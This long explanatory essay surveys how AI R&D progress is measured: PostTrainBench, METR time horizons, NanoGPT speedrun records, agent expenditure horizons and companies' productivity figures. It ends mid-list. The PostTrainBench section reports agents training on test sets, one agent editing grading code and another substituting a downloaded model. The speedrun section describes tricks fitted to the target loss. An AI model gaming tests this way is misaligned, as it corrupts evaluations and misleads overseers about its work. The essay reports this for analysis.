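Faster training code should produce the same model for less money. Improving what the model can do is a different skill, and PostTrainBench tests one version of it. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the company Thoughtful Lab created the benchmark, which Clark describes in *ImportAI 449*. An agent receives a small pretrained model and has ten hours on a single H100 chip to raise the model's score on a target test, such as a set of mathematics or programming problems. The agent must find its own data, choose a training method and build the whole training process. The benchmark uses four small models and seven target tests.

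The table shows the average scores as of March 2026 and how much of the gap between the untrained models and their human-trained versions each agent closed.

| Who did the post-training | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the pretrained models) | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| Human teams | 51.1% | 100% |

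Sonnet 4.5 achieved almost nothing on the task in September 2025, and about six months later Opus 4.6 closed more than a third of the gap. The task's creators thought full automation was still out of reach but might arrive sooner than people expected.

Unlike in RE-Bench, the humans and agents worked under different conditions. The human score comes from the finished versions of the same four models, which their developers had post-trained. Those teams were not limited to ten hours on one chip, but they were making general-purpose assistants, while each agent could concentrate on a single test. The first difference favours the human teams and the second favours the agents, so the distance to 51.1% is a poor guide to how far agents are from replacing a post-training team. The rise from one agent to the next is more meaningful, because the agents all worked under the same limits.

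Cheating complicates even that comparison. The rules forbid training on the test questions, altering the grading software and substituting another model, but agents did all three. Some trained on the test set directly or hid its questions among supposedly synthetic examples. An agent running in OpenAI's Codex changed the grading code to inflate its scores, and Claude once downloaded a model that someone else had post-trained. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset containing problems derived from one of the tests, which is harder to detect and may not have been deliberate. According to Clark, more capable agents seemed better at finding such shortcuts. Rising scores on such a benchmark can therefore reflect better cheating as well as better training, unless the organisers keep improving their checks.

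### How METR calculates a time horizon

A rise from 3x to 52x on one test can't be compared with a rise from 9.9% to 23.2% on another. METR's time horizon puts many tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure after timing experts on the RE-Bench tasks, the larger HCAST collection and 66 new, shorter tasks.

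METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length *t*, which in simplified form is

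chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

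The horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and later every four. By early 2026 it was becoming too long for the tasks to measure well. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached about five hours. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to separate the best models. METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

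### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded with a set of longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them and found that the horizon on tasks with checkable answers was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.3. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

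The work-week figure is less certain than the trend. METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks, as Faisal also reports. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, varying the treatment of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could be wrong too if better experts worked on the harder tasks, and METR has not published the data needed to check this.

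The trend is evidence that AI progress on these tasks sped up at some point between 2019 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that it is still accelerating. The change in doubling time from four months to 3.6 months is 10%, hardly more than a change of method can produce. So far the chart looks like a line that steepened once and then kept its slope, and a new recurring gain would produce the same shape.

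Part of the bend may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

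Anthropic's models crossed the easy stretch between March 2024, when Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half. Some of the apparent acceleration in that year could be an effect of the measure. The later increase to about a work week came after this stretch, so it needs another explanation, unless the longest tasks have a similar easy stretch that researchers have too little data to see.

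METR also added tasks that no program can grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier it had placed every model clearly below. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a growth rate that could be compared with the 3.6 months.

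### Why a fixed score flatters AI

A fixed score makes a task easy both to measure and to train on. When a program can grade an attempt in seconds, a developer can use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of similar tasks, and an agent can check its own work as it goes. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on skills whose results are harder to check.

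The people who write such a task do part of the research in advance. In Anthropic's speedup test, they had already decided that speed was the goal and that the correctness checks covered everything else that mattered. RE-Bench had the same limitation, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that its tasks had a smaller scope, clearer aims and quicker feedback than real research engineering. A researcher at a frontier laboratory may have to decide whether an idea is worth testing in an expensive experiment, with no score to consult until the experiment is over. An improvement on a small model may also fail on a large one, and a ten-hour test on one chip can't reveal that.

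Anthropic's test of research judgement shows slower progress than its speedup test. Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the researchers' detours 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5, the company's best model five months earlier. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two tests use different units and a percentage can't rise 17-fold from 51%. But the judgement test shows that the models have also improved at work that isn't scored automatically.

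In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capability. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

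Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

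These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. The longer horizons are extrapolated from general capability scores; METR did not measure them for those models. The human times may also differ, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code might finish in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. If the companies' figures reflect their own employees' speed, the same AI performance would count as a much shorter horizon. But adjusting for a sixfold difference in human times would still leave more than a fivefold gap where the ratio is 33. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than the extrapolations had predicted.

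## Whether AI gains add up in public records

Unlike Anthropic's speedup test, public optimisation contests keep earlier improvements. Each entrant starts from the program that holds the current record and tries to beat it, so a contest's history shows how fast improvements accumulate. Some entrants now credit AI systems, which gives a rough measure of what AI can add to programs that people have already worked on for years.

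### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text as fast as they can. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and trains on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, set up the contest. Its starting point in May 2024 was a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes. *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, by BlinkDL, preserves the contest's instructions from November 2024, which fixed the data and the model's number of active parameters but allowed anything else.

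With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between then and March 2026. These records cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. METR graded each one by where the idea came from and by depth, from shallow changes such as upgrading a library to breakthroughs that other developers widely adopt.

| Origin of the idea | Meaning | Combined speedup |
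|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7x |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | 3.0x |
| Invented | New in the contest | 1.6x |

Most of the 31x speedup therefore came from outside the contest. The first 20 records, up to January 2025, mainly brought an old program up to date with published research. Only one of them was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. Shallow and moderate changes account for 21x of the 31x. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool.

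Progress was also uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell 20% by October. Measuring only from July would make progress look much faster than it was over the whole period.

### How Muon reached frontier models

The invention among the first 20 records was Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training). For each matrix of parameters, training produces a gradient, a matrix of the same shape that gives the direction in which to change them. A few directions usually dominate the gradient. Muon averages recent gradients and rescales the average so that every direction counts about equally. In symbols, it factors the averaged gradient into *USV*ᵀ, where *S* holds the sizes of the directions, and replaces it with *UV*ᵀ. Calculating this exactly would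 be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 2% to the training time.

Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. Its developers had worked out many of the details in an earlier image-recognition contest, and the approximation method came from a draft paper by two other researchers, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse.

Muon, which came from a hobby contest, then spread to frontier models thousands of times larger than those in the contest. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) list Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters), GLM-4.5 (355 billion) and Arcee Trinity (400 billion). PyTorch now includes Muon among its standard optimisers.

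Most of the contest's tricks probably won't carry over as well to larger models. According to the instructions that BlinkDL preserves, some are unlikely to work at scale, but the contest's October 2024 recipe did train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-2's level on a test of common sense for $233, versus $576 for Karpathy's version. That model is still tiny compared with frontier models, and some innovations help only at large scale, so a contest on eight chips can't detect them.

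### The records that credit AI

By April 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a human contributor. All four systems were built specifically for research and optimisation. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record time since January 2025, which gives the size of each gain.

| Record | AI system | Main change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | More efficient work across the eight chips | 1.2% |
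| 60 | Locus | Two chip operations combined into one kernel | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in a kernel | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter texts early in training | 1.3% |

Together, the AI systems' records cut training time by 3.8%. Over the same period, from record 32 to record 72, the time fell by 44%, from 159.4 seconds to 89.8. The AI systems' records made up about 10% of the records and about 7% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. They reduced the time by an average of 1.0% each, compared with 1.4% for all records in that period.

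METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. Four records are too few to show that AI finds only shallow ideas. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random will include no inventions about 20% of the time. METR likewise notes that the four look much like recent human contributions.

The evidence is also incomplete because the teams did not publish how much computing they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work. "Shallow" understates Station's contribution, because Station found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months.

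### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy ran a much simpler experiment called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one H100 chip, keeps the edit if the loss improves, and tries again. The code came from nanochat, Karpathy's small-scale project for building a chatbot. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and kept around 20. Together, the kept changes shortened the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%.

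That gain is nearly three times the combined gain of the four speedrun records, and it came from about 58 hours on a single chip. The difference is probably due more to the starting point than to the agent. Karpathy had tuned nanochat by hand and missed these changes, while dozens of people had already competed to make the speedrun code faster.

The gains from the 20 edits did add up when combined. Most of the edits adjusted settings, such as the optimiser's constants, and one kind only changed the random seed, so any gain from it was luck. Cunningham and Shetty quote Karpathy as saying that the work was not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research and that the agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

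Other systems soon went further on the same task. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, from June 2026, reports that the company's automated system beat the best previous autoresearch score by a margin equivalent to a 1.3x speedup. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already found more of the possible speedups, the same system cut the time by 2.8%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

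### The apple-picking model

Agents tend to start fast and then stall, so one that finds an 11% improvement in two days may find little more in the next two. Cunningham and Shetty explain this by comparing the possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks faster than a person for the same money but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach all the apples.

Suppose the agent can reach a fraction *λ* of the apples. Let *x*_H and *x*_A be the money spent on people and on the agent, and *r*_H and *r*_A the rates at which each finds apples that nobody has picked. Then

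share of apples left = *λ* e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose an agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with *r*_A = 1 and *r*_H = 0.1 per $1,000.

| Money spent | Apples found by the agent alone | Apples found by people alone |
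|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

For the same total spending, the agent finds more apples than people do until about $3,400. But a sensible developer would switch to people at about $1,350, because by then the agent has picked most of the apples within its reach, and the next dollar would buy more apples if spent on people. At that point the agent has found 22% of the apples, which would have cost about $2,500 in human work, so it has saved the developer roughly $1,200.

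Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work on optimising a program. The gain comes only once, because running the same agent again finds almost nothing, and an agent of similar ability will also do badly on a program that another agent has already optimised.

In this model, a new agent improves the program once, and people then continue to improve it at the same proportional rate as before. This is an isolated gain. Gains recur if each new generation of agents can find somewhat harder improvements than the last. They compound only if the improvements one generation finds raise the next generation's ability to find harder ones by more than the previous increase.

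The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It assumes that people and agents work separately, though most researchers now use AI as they work. It also assumes a fixed set of apples, but one human discovery can create many small adjustments for an agent to find. In that case, agents would keep contributing as long as people kept having ideas.

### Expenditure horizons

The two columns in the example cross at a budget called the agent's expenditure horizon. In July 2026 METR estimated this horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, for which it first had to work out how much human progress cost.

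METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records by then. For six of these records, they estimated 142 hours of work and a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. After correcting those estimates against the interviews, METR arrived at 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

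A 1% gain took about as much labour when the record was near 1.5 minutes as it had at three minutes, which is surprising because the easy ideas should have been running out. With constant effort, this produces recurring gains but no acceleration.

METR then gave six models the code of record 78, from March 2026, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making the code about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have made the code about 4% faster.

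Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make steady progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final code. Training times and losses vary from run to run, so an agent that tests hundreds of variants and keeps the best score is partly selecting lucky runs. These two models therefore had horizons of $0, while the other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

Some of the remaining gains were of doubtful value. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and about 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the data-loading code, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". The rejected changes included tricks fitted to the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. Agents had cheated more openly in earlier trials, so METR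 took control of the timer, calculated the loss itself and checked that each model began untrained.

Another problem is that models may remember published improvements instead of finding their own. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 applied later contestants' improvements and named them as known speedrun techniques. METR therefore used record 78, after checking that none of the models could describe the records that followed it.

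The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true price is probably above $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which is a lot compared with the 1,650 hours it estimated for everyone's work on the contest. In addition, 70% to 90% of the agents' cost went to experiments that METR thinks they ran inefficiently. The omitted hours and the inefficient experiments both make the agents look worse than they are. But even a horizon of $14,400 is small compared with the $250,000 that METR estimates people's work on the contest was worth.

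### Newer models on the optimiser track

The newest models in METR's study were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The company Prime Intellect has tested those two on another track of the speedrun. Contestants on that track may change only the optimiser and related settings, and they try to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

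In May 2026, Prime Intellect used its spare chips to run agents on this track. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, but it did so by combining and tuning methods that human contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on the baseline. This fits the idea that human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents to find.

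Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, covers 153 runs across 18 models, all without internet access. The runs started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim by then was 2,600. The table shows the share of that gap each model closed.

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Days to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |
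| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap, so GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 are effectively tied. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is much too large to be explained by this variation between runs. Earlier agents struggled even to copy known improvements. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, agents had to re-implement successive NanoGPT records, and the best recovered less than half of the human speedup.

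Fable 5 also doubled its gain after the first day, so it had not yet run out of improvements to find. Prime Intellect attributes the best models' success mainly to careful experiments. These models repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. Weaker models dropped good ideas after one unlucky run or a crash caused by their own bug.

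But Fable 5 was making progress that people had already made, and it did not reach their record. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Closing most of a known gap is much easier than beating the record, because people have already shown that improvements exist. Prime Intellect also cites a test by Intology, the company behind Locus, in which agents worked on the original timed contest for under three days and reproduced less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

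### METR's survey of discoveries

One contest could be unusual, so in August 2026 METR collected public records of discovery in several fields and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. The slope changed sharply for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
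| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI clearly contributed to the rise in recorded flaws. METR confirmed that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, and another nine came from groups connected with AI. But AI was credited on only 11% of Firefox's flaws and 1.3% of Microsoft's. Serious flaws also increased more slowly than minor ones.

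METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on optimisation, but four of the series provide only weak evidence. The series for Gurobi, a commercial program that solves planning problems, ends in 2025. The leaderboard of the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia text has not changed since 2023, and the best proved bound on how the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size last improved in 2024. These three series are too sparse to show a change that began in 2026. MIPLIB, a library of hard planning problems, has a fuller history but does not consistently label contributions from AI.

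Stockfish, a chess program, provides the best evidence against a general acceleration. Testers play 20,000 games between every new version and the same opponent, and the program has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 with no sign of speeding up. Developers have credited a language model in only one accepted change, and that change made the program 0.6% faster. This could mean that AI can't improve Stockfish or that few people have tried to use it for that.

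The other two series are the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speedruns. NanoGPT had five AI-credited records by August, one more than in April. In CIFAR-10, an image-recognition contest, Hiverge's system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is large for a single record but not exceptional in that contest's history. People may have used AI without saying so. METR thinks this could explain why NanoGPT records became more regular after September 2025. If so, the count of five understates AI's contribution.

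### Why vulnerabilities but not optimisation

Secrecy at the laboratories may explain part of the difference, since people who find a security flaw normally report it so that someone can fix it. But secrecy doesn't explain the lack of change in Stockfish or NanoGPT, where anyone with access to a good model can submit an improvement and gain some fame.

Laboratories also limit what their public models will do. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company made Fable 5 less effective at requests for help with frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines. At first, Anthropic did not tell users they were getting weaker help. These limits may hold outsiders back, but Fable 5 appeared only in June 2026, five months after METR's suggested turning point. The limits also did not stop Fable 5 from getting the best result in Prime Intellect's test, which was a small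 training task.

Money seems to explain more. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview. That is 400 times METR's estimate of the value of all human work on NanoGPT, and METR's own agents had budgets of at most $10,000 each. Nobody has spent comparable sums on public optimisation contests, so it is unclear what agents could achieve with far larger budgets.

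The problems also differ. A large program can contain hundreds of separate flaws, and finding one doesn't make the others harder to find or less worth reporting. A speedup has to work with every earlier speedup in the same short program, and it counts only if it beats the best result so far. The apple-picking model therefore predicts a surge in discovered vulnerabilities, because agents are searching millions of lines of code that people have never thoroughly checked, and much smaller gains on a program that experts have already optimized.

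### Records since August

The NanoGPT record has since fallen far faster than METR's survey would have suggested. In one entry on Brunborg's list, the time dropped from 67.56 seconds to 39.9. That entry combined several changes, including lower-precision arithmetic, a shallower network, a new optimiser and an 84.6-million-row table of common word sequences. On 28 October 2026 Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

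The last step exploits repetition in text. While the AI chips train the model, the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that most often follow a given sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur only a few times in the text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19 with hints and 3.4 to 4.6 without them. But most of the benefit comes from stock phrases.

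The drop from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 is a 6x speedup, slightly more than the combined speedup from all earlier records since January 2025. It equals about 178 successive gains of 1%, which would have cost roughly $440,000 at METR's price per 1% gain. That is well above METR's estimate for the entire contest up to April. A fixed price per 1% is a poor guide to cost when a single idea can produce a speedup this large.

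It is less clear how much the idea would help a frontier model. The hints let a small network look up what it would otherwise have to learn, and a much larger network can already memorise more of these phrases. The table might also have been disputed under the contest's 2024 rules, which forbade changes to the data pipeline.

Brunborg's list describes each change without naming the people or AI systems behind it, so it can't show how much of the tenfold speedup from 67.56 seconds is due to AI. If the next records go back to saving 1% each, the two large gains of autumn 2026 will look isolated. Showing that AI gains compound would require further jumps and evidence that AI systems found them.

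## How much faster AI makes researchers and engineers

Agents in the speedrun tests worked mostly alone. Inside AI companies, people and agents work together all day, and the companies publish figures about it that are easy to confuse. They describe four different quantities:

- **AI's share of code:** the percentage of new lines that an AI system wrote.
- **Code per engineer:** how many lines the average engineer adds in a day, including lines an AI wrote for them.
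- **Uplift:** how many times more a person or team produces with AI help than without it.
- **Speed of research:** how quickly the company as a whole improves its models, which depends on computing power as well as people.

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If AI now writes 90 of them, its share is 90% and code per engineer has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900, its share is also 90%, but code per engineer has grown tenfold. Even then, the engineer's productivity could barely rise if nobody needed the extra 900 lines. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed in 2025 that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

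### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published figures for all four quantities.

| Period | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Staff 50% more productive | Self-reports from 132 engineers and researchers |
| March 2026 | Staff produce 4x as much | Median self-estimate of 130 research staff |
| May 2026 | Claude writes over 80% of code | Merged lines traced to Claude |
| April to June 2026 | 8x the code per engineer of 2024 | Merged lines per day |
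| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of research and development | Ratings by Anthropic's models |
| August 2026 | Research faster, but not yet twice as fast | Company's judgement |
| September 2026 | Claude writes over 90% of code | Securities filing |
| July to September 2026 | Over 45x the code per engineer of 2024 | Securities filing |

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code (code added to the company's main codebase) was in the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. By May 2026 it was over 80%, and that figure is probably too low. Anthropic says its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the code not credited to Claude includes files generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reports the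 September figure of 90% from the documents Anthropic filed to go public. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% could therefore come from a broader definition of code. The share also has almost no room left to grow, so it can no longer show whether AI's contribution is accelerating.

Code per engineer has no such ceiling. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality. The filing's figure for the next quarter is over 45x. The jump may come from better models and larger teams of agents, but it could also come from a change in what Anthropic counts or from a lot of unnecessary code.

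The self-estimates at least concern output that people care about. In the survey of August 2025, Anthropic (2025) found that staff used Claude in 59% of their work and felt 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. Merged pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) per engineer per day had also risen by 67%. But staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with, such as dashboards and small fixes. Some also spent more time on tasks with Claude because they had to clean up its code.

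The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll about Claude Mythos Preview. Research staff compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition sensibly tries to exclude work, such as the dashboards, that they would not have done without AI. However, respondents had to imagine a way of working that many of them had given up months before, and they work for the company that sells the model. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. In an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees gave answers ranging from 30% to 700%, so they differed in how they understood the question or in how much AI helped them.

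Outside researchers have criticised these surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that a third party interview staff, managers and leaders instead, giving most weight to employees who understand exactly how the meanings of uplift differ.

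The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes statistics that all developers could publish. Its significance depends heavily on what "leads" means, a word Campbell (2026) put in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's models rated its role, so any tendency to overrate that role would raise the figure. The estimate had been under 1% in February, and a constant bias could not explain so large an increase.

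Even if the 26% is accurate, it is hard to convert into uplift. If people led as much work as before and Claude's share was all additional, total work would have grown by 26/74, or 35%. The true uplift would be higher if AI also sped up the other 74%, and lower if Claude led mostly minor tasks. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

### METR's trials of programmers

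People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. METR showed this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is out of date, since the tools were those of early 2025. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. The lasting finding is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how much the developers thought AI changed their speed and the measured effect.

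METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

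An 18% cut in task time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

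METR decided to change the trial's design. The true speedup in late 2025 was probably larger than the table suggests, but the trial can't measure how much larger. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because a company can't form a control group if nobody there will work without AI.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, trying to avoid some of the weaknesses of Anthropic's survey. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful AI made the person's work overall. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, people who can build a dashboard in ten minutes build more dashboards, and each one counts towards speed even if it hardly matters to the project.

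Even the lower figure may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent also recalled that AI had given them a 1.3x gain in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were different, so both results could be right, but the gap gives a sense of how inaccurate memory might be. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply.

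Respondents put their uplift at 2x in March 2026, about 1.5 times the earlier level, and expected 2.5x a year later, which is 1.25 times the March 2026 level. They therefore expected AI to keep helping more, but not at an accelerating rate.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Code volume avoids the problem of memory, because it records what people did. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's 8x figure implies an uplift of more than 2x for its researchers from coding agents alone. The argument has five premises:

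1. A line of code is worth as much in 2026 as before AI, so 8x the lines means 8x the coding output.
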